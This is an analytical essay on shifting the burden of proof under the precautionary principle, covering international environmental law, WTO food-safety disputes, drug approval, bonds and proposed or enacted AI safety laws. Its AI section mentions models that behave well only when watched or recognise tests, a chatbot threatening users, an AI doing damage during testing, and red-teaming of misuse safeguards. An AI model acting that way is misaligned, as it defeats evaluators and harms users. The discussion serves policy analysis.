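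Kandala believes the burden of proof is already shifting to those who want to carry out a risky activity, and defends the shift with the usual argument that they know most about the activity and profit from it. As evidence of the shift, Kandala cites the 1982 World Charter for Nature, a 1988 convention on mining in Antarctica, Weeramantry's opinion, and Judge Rüdiger Wolfrum's opinion in a 2001 dispute between Ireland and the United Kingdom over a nuclear fuel plant.

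This evidence is weak because the Charter is not a binding treaty, the Antarctic convention never came into force, and the two judges wrote only for themselves. According to the article's abstract, the shift goes the other way, with treaties requiring developers to show that an activity is harmless and courts requiring opponents to show that it is harmful. That description fits the pulp mills judgment better.

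Kandala also reports the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener's objection that a reversal would replace "innocent until proven guilty" with "guilty until proven innocent". The comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because criminal courts favor the defendant to avoid convicting an innocent person, which they treat as the worse error. For a chemical that might poison a river, the worse error may be missing the danger.

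The Court returned to precaution in July 2025, when it advised the General Assembly on countries' duties regarding climate change. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) describes precaution as a guiding principle for interpreting other rules, not as a separate obligation under the climate treaties. Countries should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay preventive action. A country that ignored "plausible indications of potential risks" would breach its duty of due diligence, the duty to take the care that its circumstances allow. Countries must also seek the scientific information they need to judge how likely and serious a harm is, and assess especially significant projects before those projects go ahead.

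These passages require countries to act on weaker evidence and to gather more, but they don't reverse the burden of persuasion. The opinion does require countries outside the climate treaties to demonstrate that their policies meet their obligations under general international law, but that burden comes from staying outside the treaties, not from precaution. Foster, in *Science and the Precautionary Principle*, praises the Court's treatment of precaution as thorough and careful. She also points out that precaution applies to remedies for climate change, since the Court expects countries to be prudent with technologies that create further risks. In her view, these could include schemes to reflect sunlight away from the earth.

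### A risk that is more than hypothetical

Courts have been more willing to accept a partial shift, in which a government may restrict a product on incomplete evidence but has its own duties. The first is to show that there is reason for concern.

Farmers added virginiamycin, an antibiotic made by Pfizer, to feed to make animals grow faster. The EU banned this use in 1998 because bacteria that became resistant to the drug in animals might spread to people and also resist related drugs that doctors needed. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that there was no immediate risk to public health, but the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002).

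The judges said that a precautionary measure may not rest on a purely hypothetical risk or "mere conjecture". The data available at the time must adequately support the claim that the risk exists, but need not prove it. Officials may also depart from their advisers' opinion if they have reasons of comparable scientific weight.

This test is not hard to meet. The Commission says officials should take account of a minority scientific view if the scientists who hold it are credible and reputable. In a dispute over hormones in beef, the appeals body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) held that a risk assessment need not quantify the risk or show that it exceeds some minimum.

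A test this easy to meet will let through many false alarms. If scientists run 20 independent tests on a harmless chemical, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. A single worrying result is therefore a good reason to investigate and perhaps to restrict sales in the meantime, but a poor reason for a permanent ban.

### Temporary measures and the duty to find out more

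The WTO's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health generally requires governments to have sufficient scientific evidence for their restrictions. Article 5.7 makes an exception when the evidence is insufficient. The appeals body, as the Commission reports, has divided the exception into four conditions, all of which a government must meet:

- The relevant scientific information is insufficient.
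- The government bases the measure on the information that is available.
- The government seeks the additional information needed for a more objective assessment of the risk.
- It reviews the measure within a reasonable period.

Article 5.7 makes the government that imposes the restriction responsible for seeking better evidence, whereas a full reversal would leave this to the company. The two are compatible because a government can meet its duty by ordering the company to pay for a study. The Commission's guidelines allow a precautionary measure to assign responsibility for producing evidence in this way.

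A country that neglects its duty to investigate can lose the right to rely on Article 5.7. To keep out a moth, Japan required exporters to test their pest treatments separately on each variety of apples, cherries and other fruit. In 1999 the WTO's appeals body ruled that Article 5.7 did not cover this requirement, because Japan had neither looked for evidence that the varieties differed nor reviewed the requirement within a reasonable period. The agreement had been in effect for about four years. A reasonable period has no fixed length and depends on the case, including how hard the information is to get.

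The Commission takes an even more flexible view. It considers a measure provisional because it depends on the progress of science, not because it has a time limit. The measure may remain as long as the data are inconclusive and the risk seems too high. This is understandable, since a chemical doesn't become safer when a deadline passes. The Commission adds that tight budgets and political priorities should not excuse long delays in the research, but a government that is content with its ban has little reason to speed the research up.

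The EU's restrictions on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones show how long a provisional measure can last. The EU lost the WTO case over its original ban in 1998, and the United States then imposed extra tariffs on $116.8 million of European goods a year. In 2003 the EU made its ban on one hormone permanent and its ban on five others provisional while it sought fuller information. In 2008 the WTO's appeals body could not decide whether the provisional ban met the conditions of Article 5.7. The ban was still in force more than twenty years after it began.

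A better rule would set a deadline for a new decision, without making the restriction lapse automatically. By that date, the government would have to publish what it had learned and justify the restriction again. The restriction would end if the government had not arranged the research it promised.

### Proportionality and the sandeel dispute

A restriction must also be proportionate. The Commission says that a total ban may sometimes be the only possible response, but that officials should consider milder measures that give the same protection, such as reducing exposure or advising vulnerable people. They should also compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of doing nothing.

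Sandeels are small fish that puffins and other seabirds eat in large numbers. Danish and other boats catch them for fishmeal. In March 2024 the British and Scottish governments closed the English part of the North Sea and all Scottish waters to sandeel fishing. *Regulatory Autonomy in Post-Brexit Waters* (Harrison, 2025) reports that seabird numbers in Scotland had fallen by 48 percent since 1986. The closures applied to every country's boats, but the EU had about 97 percent of the sandeel quota, and Britain had already stopped its own boats from fishing for sandeels. The EU took the dispute to arbitration under its trade agreement with Britain.

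In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Ruling* (2025), the three arbitrators cited the pulp mills judgment for the rule that each side must prove the facts it relies on. Since the EU was challenging the closures, it had to show that they broke the agreement. The rule therefore favored an environmental measure, although it had counted against Argentina's environmental claim in the pulp mills case. A government that can restrict an activity by itself thus has an advantage in any later dispute, because its opponents must prove that it was wrong.

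The agreement requires each side to base fishing restrictions on the best available scientific advice. The advice for English waters came partly from a computer model of the North Sea's food web, which predicted that closing all British waters would increase the total weight of seabirds by 7 percent over ten years. The EU pointed out several flaws in the model. The arbitrators decided that the EU had to show that the flaws were serious enough to discredit the advice, but did not have to build a better model. They thought the model had probably overestimated the benefits, but still accepted the advice.

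The arbitrators did not decide whether precaution could have justified the closures if the science had been inadequate. Britain conceded that a government can't invoke precaution in good faith if it has deliberately avoided information that was easy to get. The same rule would be sensible for companies, because they shouldn't benefit from avoiding such information either.

England and Scotland got different results on proportionality:

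| | English waters | Scottish waters |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost to the EU fleet | £41.2 million a year in revenue | £3.1 to £4.0 million a year |
| EU's right of access until June 2026 | Not properly weighed | Weighed |
| Reason for acting before then | No analysis of urgency | Bird flu had killed many seabirds |
| Result | Breach | No breach |

The agreement requires governments only to "have regard to" proportionality, so the arbitrators examined whether each government had considered and weighed the important factors, and the size of the cost did not decide the matter. The officials who closed English waters had considered the cost to European boats, but not the EU's right to fish there during a transition period after Brexit. The Scottish officials had considered that right and explained why they could not wait.

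The UK Government's *Response to arbitration tribunal final report* called the failure a procedural error. Officials then reconsidered the decision, this time weighing the EU's rights. Advice published by the UK Government (2025) estimated the worst-case loss at about £30 million in revenue a year and argued that seabirds weakened by bird flu could not wait until the transition period ended. On May 19, three weeks after the ruling, Britain decided to keep English waters closed.

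The EU won on this point but did not get its boats back into English waters. Judges who check only whether officials considered a factor may do little to prevent needless restrictions. But the arbitrators held back because there is no common unit for comparing seabirds with fishing revenue, and they did not want to substitute their own judgment for the government's. A legislature that wants a stricter check could require officials to show that no milder measure would work. That can go wrong if judges demand a separate calculation for every option, as the American asbestos case showed.

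### Drugs approved before the final trials

A regulator can also let a product onto the market early and make the company finish the proof afterward. The FDA has done this since 1992 through accelerated approval, which is for drugs against serious diseases with few good treatments. For ordinary approval, a company might have to show that its cancer drug helps patients live longer, but for accelerated approval it may be enough to show that the drug shrinks tumors, if this is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company usually has to run a further trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails or the company doesn't carry it out.

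The burden of producing evidence stays with the company throughout, but doubt about the drug's benefit no longer keeps it off the market. This makes sense for a deadly disease, since patients who would die during a longer trial can't benefit from its results.

The weakness is that a company whose drug is already on sale has little reason to finish the trial. Recruiting can also be difficult, because patients who can get the drug from their doctor may not want to risk getting a placebo. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department examined the 278 accelerated approvals granted since 1992. Companies had not finished the confirmatory trials for 104 of them, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. The four longest delays ranged from five to nearly twelve years.

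Even a finished trial may not lead to a quick withdrawal. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large trial found in 2019 that it did not work, but the FDA did not withdraw approval until 2023.

These delays don't show that the early approvals were mistaken, because an unfinished trial may be difficult to run. But Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff reported in *JAMA* in 2024 that, of 46 cancer drug approvals they followed for more than five years, 20 had been shown in a confirmatory trial to help patients live longer or better. Some of the other drugs may still help patients, but their makers had not shown it.

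In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be underway before it approves a drug, and made it faster to withdraw approval. A stricter rule would make approval expire on a fixed date unless the company had delivered its results, with an extension only if the delay was not the company's fault.

In both the overdue drug trials and the provisional beef ban, the side responsible for getting better evidence benefits from not having it. The drug company can keep selling while the trial is late, and the EU can keep its ban while the science is incomplete.

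### Refundable bonds

In 1990, the economists Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed requiring a company to deposit a bond before starting a risky activity. The bond would be large enough to cover the worst harm that experts currently thought possible. The company would get the money back, with interest, as it showed that the harm had not happened or would be smaller than feared. If harm did occur, the bond would pay for repairs and compensation.

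The company bears the burden of persuasion, as in a full reversal, but only to recover its deposit. The product can stay on sale while its safety is in doubt. The company also has a reason to pay for research, because good results release the deposit sooner.

Suppose the wood preservative would earn its maker $10 million over five years, and the regulator asks for a $30 million bond. Tying up the money costs the company 3 percent a year more than the interest it receives, or $4.5 million over the five years. That leaves $5.5 million to cover the risk of losing the bond, so the company will sell only if it thinks the chance of danger is below about 18 percent. If its chemists think the chance is 50 percent, it will give up the product, even if the regulator never learns what they think.

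But the loss of the frogs was valued at $150 million, so this bond would cover only a fifth of it. A bond for the full amount would cost the company $22.5 million over the five years, more than twice what the preservative would earn. A bond that covers a very large harm can therefore amount to a ban, especially for a small company, while one the company can afford leaves the public to bear most of the loss.

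In practice, deposits are often much too small. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2019 that bonds for oil and gas wells on federal land averaged $2,122 per well, while cleaning up a well could cost about $20,000 to $145,000. Operators of offshore oil facilities have to show that they could pay claims of up to $150 million, through insurance or other means. The 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill cost BP about $65 billion, more than 400 times that amount.

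BP was rich enough to pay, but many companies would have gone bankrupt. No payment can restore an extinct species, and a bond is useless against the worldwide ruin that Taleb and colleagues fear, since there might be nobody left to compensate. If a harm takes decades to appear, the company would have to leave its money on deposit that long. Bonds work best when the possible damage is limited, appears soon and has a clear cause.

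### The wood preservative, step by step

The preservative can illustrate how these pieces might fit together. Each step below gives one side something to prove, with a consequence if it fails:

| Step | Who has to do what | If doubt remains |
|---|---|---|
| Basic testing | Company supplies a standard set of tests | On sale, if the tests are complete |
| First evidence of danger | Agency shows more than conjecture | On sale |
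| Temporary restriction | Agency shows that milder measures would not be enough, and orders a study at the company's expense | Agency has to use the milder measure |
| Review on a fixed date | Company delivers the study; agency justifies any further restriction | Off sale if the company failed to deliver; otherwise the agency must justify the restriction again |
| Conditional sale | Company monitors rivers and deposits a bond | Permission expires if the results are late |
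| Refund | Company shows that no harm occurred | On sale, but the agency keeps the bond for now |

The company first submits its standard tests, as it would under REACH, and they show nothing alarming. Then a university laboratory finds deformed tadpoles. A second laboratory finds nothing, but the first study is sound enough to count as more than conjecture. The agency puts the chance of danger at 10 percent.

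The agency considers letting the company sell the preservative with a label warning against use near water. Since people buy it mainly for jetties, the agency can show that a label would do little. It stops sales for five years and orders a larger study, choosing the laboratory itself and billing the company. Option value justifies the delay if the study is good enough. Suppose such a study would detect 80 percent of dangerous chemicals and wrongly flag 5 percent of harmless ones.

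If the study finds no harm, the chance of danger falls to 2.3 percent. Five more years of sales would then bring in $10 million, against an expected loss of about $3.4 million from the risk to the frogs, so the agency should let sales begin. If the study finds harm, the chance of danger rises to 64 percent, and the agency can easily justify a ban.

Suppose instead that disease kills the laboratory's tadpoles and the study settles nothing, although the company did everything the agency asked. The chance of danger is still 10 percent, so the expected loss is $15 million. This exceeds the $10 million from sales, so the agency can justify keeping the preservative off the market. But if the frogs were worth $80 million instead of $150 million, the expected loss would be $8 million and the agency would have to allow sales. Under a full reversal, the preservative would stay off the market in both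 cases. Under the partial shift, if the company had refused to pay for the study, the preservative would also stay off the market, whatever the frogs were worth.

If a study finds no harm, the agency first allows sales only on rivers where the rare frog doesn't live. The company deposits $30 million and pays biologists to count the common frogs there for two years. If it misses the deadline for their report, it has to stop selling, so unlike a drug company with an overdue trial, it loses money by being late. If the counts are normal, the agency allows sales on the last river, where the rare frog lives.

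Three years later, frog numbers fall on several rivers after a drought. The company blames the weather, and nobody can tell whether that is right. The company can keep selling the preservative unless the agency finds enough evidence for a new restriction, but it doesn't get its bond back until it can show that the preservative was not responsible. The agency should set a date for deciding this too, or it could keep the money indefinitely, as governments have done with provisional bans.

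The last two steps would not help if the preservative could be tried only on the river where the rare frog lives. The first runoff might kill the whole species, and monitoring would only record the extinction, so the agency would have to decide from the laboratory evidence alone.

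## Proposals and laws that would make AI developers show safety

Some researchers think that a sufficiently advanced AI system would put all of humanity in the position of the rare frogs, since monitoring is useless if no one can recover from the first serious failure. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, describe a worst case in which people can no longer control or correct a system whose goals conflict with theirs. They compare this to the climate negotiations of 1991, when the ambassador of Vanuatu said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" to explain why small island states could not wait for conclusive evidence.

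As with other products, another argument for putting the burden of proof on AI developers is that they know the most about their models. A developer chooses the training data, runs the internal tests and decides which outsiders may examine the model. Ramakrishnan (2026) writes in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that society unavoidably relies on developers to discover the risks of their own models. Ramakrishnan considers lawsuits after the harm an inadequate remedy, so government bodies or neutral experts should, in Ramakrishnan's view, make sure beforehand that developers investigate those risks properly.

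Druzin and colleagues go further and would transfer the burden of proof to developers, keeping AI products off the market until their potential adverse effects are "fully understood". They concede that this reading of the precautionary principle lacks sufficient international support, and the International Court of Justice rejected it in the pulp mills case. Requiring full understanding is also stricter than the standard for medicines, since companies sold aspirin for about 70 years before anyone understood how it worked.

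### Numerical limits on catastrophe

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) made an earlier proposal based on probabilities instead of full understanding. A regulator would set a maximum probability for each kind of disaster, and developers would have to show that they stay below it. The proposal drew partly on nuclear regulation in the United States, where reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Its illustrative limits were 1 in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

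These limits have no time period. If a limit of 1 in 100,000 applied to each model, and companies released 100 such models, the total risk could reach about 1 in 1,000.

Wasil and colleagues wanted evidence about a model's behavior, its internal workings and its training. In one test of behavior, a novice trains a model by giving it feedback, and an expert then checks whether it has learned the task or only how to please the novice. In a test of internal workings, the developer would receive perhaps 100 models, an unknown number of which follow instructions only when they infer that someone is watching. The developer would have to identify these models using only cases in which all the models behave identically.

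Nobody could have supplied much of this evidence in 2024. Wasil and colleagues wrote that research on the internal workings of models had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety, and that formal guarantees were rare. Developers would have had to rely mostly on how their models behaved, which is weak evidence if a model can recognize when it is being tested.

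The formula of Ord and colleagues also shows that a developer could satisfy a regulator who already thought the danger remote, but hardly one who was seriously worried. Suppose the developer's safety argument has a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw. If the regulator thinks the risk of disaster would be 1 in 1,000 given a flaw, the possibility of a flaw adds 1 in 100,000 to the total risk, which is the most the limit allows. If the regulator thinks the risk would be 10 percent, it adds 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the limit.

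*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also recommends affirmative safety, but with "good, not perfect" thresholds that include a margin for error. It acknowledges that estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range rather than a clear line. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable. This let the companies choose their own limits, as most later laws also do.

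### A prohibition until scientists agree

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American organization concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published its Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition should not end until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supports building it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama. The blogger TheZvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, counted 32,214 signatures soon after the statement came out.

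The statement puts the burden of persuasion on whoever wants to build superintelligence, and it sets a demanding standard, since a consensus requires convincing most of the skeptics. It doesn't assign the research to anyone. Its second condition concerns public support rather than safety, so the prohibition would stay if every scientist were satisfied and the public still said no. This is closer to the principle that nobody may impose a serious danger on others without their consent.

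*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) cites the institute's own poll, in which 64 percent of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. The press release also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement and says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. However, the demand would amount to a ban if nobody could meet it.

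### What would count as proof

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks nobody has said what would meet the requirement to show safety. He debated the statement in November 2025 with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, on Shapira's podcast *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball pointed out that aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for positive statements about parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, rather than proof that its plane will never crash. He doubted that anyone could write a list of such statements for a system that people use for almost everything.

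Tegmark replied that a law wouldn't need to define superintelligence. It would name the harms that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons, and companies would estimate the risks and benefits for an "FDA for AI". Independent experts would reject a powerful system until the company showed that it would keep control of it.

That answer settles who decides, but not where the numbers would come from. Reactor engineers can estimate risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, and drug companies can count side effects in patients. Nobody has comparable records for loss of control over an AI system more capable than its makers.

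The comparison with drugs has another weakness, which is a bigger problem for Tegmark than for Ball. Requiring proof of safety just before sale makes sense for a new drug because it does no harm in storage, but an AI system can do damage during a test, as the Mythos 5 incident showed. A license to sell would come too late to prevent the danger that most concerns the signatories, which is why their statement covers development.

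But Ball also objects that researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it, which a prohibition on development would prevent. If the law exempts one authorized group, that group has a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, which Ball considers dangerous in itself. TheZvi quotes him as saying that he would have kept quiet about a statement that nobody should ever build superintelligence, and that his concern is the phrase "until proven safe." This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, because he had thought the phrase was a concession to people like Ball.

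TheZvi, who also signed, agrees that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe and asks only that developers reduce the risk to an acceptable level. This standard is more reasonable, but it brings back the problem of estimating the risk.

### When a ban may be the right result

A law that requires proof of safety is a ban if nobody can supply the proof. Supporters can accept this and argue that a ban is right as long as the danger remains. Ball put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01 percent during the debate, though he later said he had made the number up on the spot, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a rebroadcast of the debate. By the threshold formula, a ban is the better choice even at that probability if the catastrophe would be more than 9,999 times as bad as needlessly giving up the technology. The rebroadcast's host could not see himself going below 1 percent,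 which lowers the threshold to 99 times as bad. Many people would say that human extinction exceeds both thresholds.

This calculation leaves out the countervailing risk, *K*. If one country stops, a less careful one may go ahead. If all of them stop except one authorized project, whoever runs it may abuse the power. When either danger is as bad as the one the ban would prevent, no probability of catastrophe justifies the ban. Ball's argument about who would enforce a prohibition is therefore stronger than his argument that nobody can prove a negative. Someone who believes the United States and China could agree on a ban and verify it has little reason to be troubled by the lack of proof.

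Waiting also does harm. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. The condition is ordinary death, which a superintelligence might postpone for a very long time. Suppose people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and a safe superintelligence would give them 1,400. Launching it would then increase their life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone were below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

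Bostrom doesn't consider a 97 percent risk acceptable, and he adds more complicated models because the simple one leaves out, among other things, how the gains and losses are distributed. The simple model also compares launching now with never launching, whereas most supporters of precaution want to wait. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of the world's population. If the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, a year's delay is worthwhile for people now alive if it lowers that risk by about 0.7 percentage points. The first years of safety research might well achieve that reduction, but later years might not. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes a similar conclusion from Bostrom's abstract, that under many assumptions it is best to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Under a full reversal of the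 burden of proof, the pause would continue even if another year of research barely reduced the risk.

The result depends on counting only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent all future generations, to whom a ten-year delay would hardly matter. The comparison to surgery is also generous, because a surgeon operates on one consenting patient. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

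### Who gains from a strict rule

Ball expects a powerful regulator to attract people with other aims. A law meant to prevent extinction might end up requiring developers to show that a model won't put anyone out of work. Industries that AI threatens would then have a way to block it.

Large AI companies could benefit too, because the expense would be harder for small competitors to bear. If the evidence for one model cost $20 million, a company that earns $20 billion a year would spend 0.1 percent of its annual revenue on it, while a startup that has raised $50 million would spend 40 percent of its funding. Legislators can exempt small developers, as several of the laws described below do, but the rule would then not cover a small company that trained a dangerous model.

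Tegmark expects the opposite effect. He estimates that leading AI companies spend about 1 percent of their budgets on safety, far less than drug companies spend on trials, and thinks they would compete to meet a standard if their sales depended on it. Both effects are likely, as they are for chemicals. The host of *Cognitive Revolution* signed the statement but dislikes the idea of an FDA for AI and would accept one only if nothing better is available.

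### Demanding proof of harm first

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that waiting for evidence of danger before regulating, as opponents of reversal often recommend, makes that evidence harder to get. The companies that would face regulation produce or fund much of the research, and they choose what to disclose. In early 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report explaining what caused it.

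A company may also avoid writing down what it knows. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns engineers against describing a design flaw in an email, since the message could later help someone suing the company. A good safety record may be weak evidence when failures are rare. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. By the exact form of the rule of three, nine successful flights rule out only failure rates above 28 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

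So a government that insists on proof of harm also assigns a burden of proof, and assigns it to people who lack the data. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do with a model, from process rules, such as duties to register models, assess their risks and report incidents. They argue that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They don't conclude that developers must prove safety. They list 15 process measures, of which, by their count in February 2025, the EU had enacted nine and the United States one.

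The historical examples are one-sided. They include tobacco, acid rain and climate change, where industries demanded more proof of dangers that turned out to be real, but not false alarms like saccharin. This matters less for process rules than for a ban, because an unnecessary report does much less harm than an unnecessary prohibition. The argument is convincing as a reason to shift the burden of producing evidence, but it doesn't establish who should lose if the reports are inconclusive.

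### A safety case for one kind of misuse

A safety case is the most developed answer to Ball's question about what a developer could positively show. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through one for an imaginary AI assistant that could help an amateur cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show that its safeguards keep the added risk below a set limit, because it has already found that the model is capable of this and so can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous.

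The safeguards include training the model to refuse, separate programs that screen questions and answers, identity checks, and bans for suspicious users. The developer tests them in stages:

- Experts write a set of harmful requests that an amateur would need answered.
- The developer pays a team of skilled testers to get the answers anyway, and records how long each success takes.
- A second team finds out how much time a banned user would lose in getting a new account, and the developer adds this to the total.
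- A mathematical model converts the delay into an estimate of harm.

The last stage is the least familiar. Let *a* be the number of attempts a year, *D* the damage from a successful one, and *p* the average chance of success. The expected damage is then *a* × *p* × *D*. The safeguards work by using up an attacker's time, which lowers *p*. Suppose 50 amateurs a year each spend 100 days trying to make a weapon that would kill 100 people:

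| | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 0.1% | 5 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | 100 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.4% | 20 |

The assistant with safeguards adds 15 expected deaths a year to the 5 that would happen anyway. If the limit is 10, the developer has to improve the safeguards before release.

The testing continues after release, because many more users will then look for weaknesses. The developer promises to respond within a month if someone finds a method that defeats all the safeguards, by withdrawing access if necessary. A month is soon enough in the paper's simulation, where the risk takes three months to reach the limit after such a discovery because an amateur still needs time to build the weapon.

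A regulator could check most of this. She could ask whether the testers were good enough, repeat the experiment with her own team, or dispute the number of attempts. That is much better than a company's assurance that its model is safe.

Much of the evidence is still expert judgment. Clymer and colleagues call their formula a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and say that some of its assumptions are false but can be made cautious. The argument rests on 11 basic claims. If each had an independent 95 percent chance of being true, there would be only a 57 percent chance that all of them were true. But one false claim would not necessarily push the risk over the limit if the other estimates were cautious enough.

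The case also covers only amateurs with less than $30,000. It would not work for an attack that needs only a few quick answers, since the developer could not react in time. One of the 11 claims is that the model behaves the same in tests as in use. For misuse by amateurs, this claim can be supported by arguing that the model has no plausible motive to pretend. A safety case about losing control of the model could not rely on that argument, because it would have to rule out a hidden motive. So Ball's question has a fairly good answer for some specific dangers, but so far a poor one for superintelligence.

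### California and New York

California's legislature came closest to requiring such a case. Its bill SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and aimed to prevent "critical harms" such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Early versions required a developer to provide "reasonable assurance" that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk of these harms. In August 2024, after objections from AI companies, legislators changed this to a duty to take "reasonable care".

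Reasonable assurance depends on the result, whereas reasonable care depends on the developer's conduct. Suppose a developer has run every sensible test and still can't tell whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon. It could hardly offer reasonable assurance, but it might well have taken reasonable care. Neither version fully reversed the burden of proof, because no official had to approve a model before release. The state would have had to sue and persuade a court that the developer had broken the law.

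Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Casper and colleagues quote his demand for rules "rooted in science and fact". He also objected that the bill singled out the largest models, whether or not people used them for anything risky.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Each developer decides how much risk its plan allows, so one with a lax plan can comply by following it. But developers may not make false statements about the risk, and outsiders can compare their plans.

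The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the act close to California's. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

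### The European Union

The EU AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". Their developers must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer can rebut this presumption by showing that its model is an exception, so it carries the burden of persuasion on this one point.

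A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. The developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, including a margin of safety, and should not go ahead with a model that fails them. It sends the Commission's AI Office a report justifying its decision. The report is much like a safety case, except that the developer chooses the limit and decides whether the model meets it.

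Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict or withdraw a model. Before it can require a developer to reduce a risk, its own evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern". That is a fairly low standard of proof, but the Commission has to meet it, and the model can stay on sale while doubt remains.

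The environmental campaigner David Kyler wants something much closer to the Wingspread statement, which he quotes in full in *Humanity must adopt safeguards on AI before it gets out of control*. He repeats a complaint that the EU also lets developers judge whether their systems fall into the separate "high-risk" category, for uses such as hiring. According to Financier Worldwide's *Risks and responsibilities*, a proposed EU directive on liability would have helped people after they were harmed, by presuming that the AI system caused the damage unless the company showed otherwise. The Commission shelved the proposal.

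### The American framework of 2026

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. As written, it shifts only part of the burden of producing evidence, since developers provide the models and the government can examine them.

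| Law or framework | Who produces the evidence | Who bears the burden of persuasion | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early version | Developer | State, in court | Developer lacked "reasonable assurance" |
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | Developer | State, in court | Developer did not take "reasonable care" |
| SB 53 | Developer | State, in court | Developer broke its own plan or the disclosure rules |
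| RAISE Act, as amended | Developer | State, in court | Much the same as under SB 53 |
| EU AI Act and Code | Developer; Commission can run its own evaluation | Commission, if it demands a reduction in risk | A "serious and substantiated concern" |
| US framework | Developer gives access; government examines the model | Nobody, officially | No published standard |

In practice, the American system may be the strictest of these. The government used export controls that same month to make Anthropic withdraw two models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an analysis on the legal site Lawfare (October 2026), concludes that developers now effectively need permission. If so, they bear a burden of persuasion that no statute imposes.

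They also can't know how strong their evidence has to be. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A drug company denied approval can compare its results with a published standard and dispute the decision in court. An AI developer that gets a call from an official has no such standard, and the public can't tell whether the official asked for too much or too little.

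## AI systems held back as a precaution, and whether it was needed

In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare analysis of American licensing, Conner (2026) asks which models the government's unpublished framework covers and who may see it. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Conner explains why companies treat a voluntary framework as binding. Ten days after the executive order, the government forced Anthropic to take two models off the market, which showed what it could do to a company that didn't cooperate.

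That order was an official measure, so it could be a regulatory false positive. More often, companies have held back their own models. Those decisions can also be unnecessary, but they don't meet the definition because they aren't official measures. A company that holds back a model by mistake loses the sales itself.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

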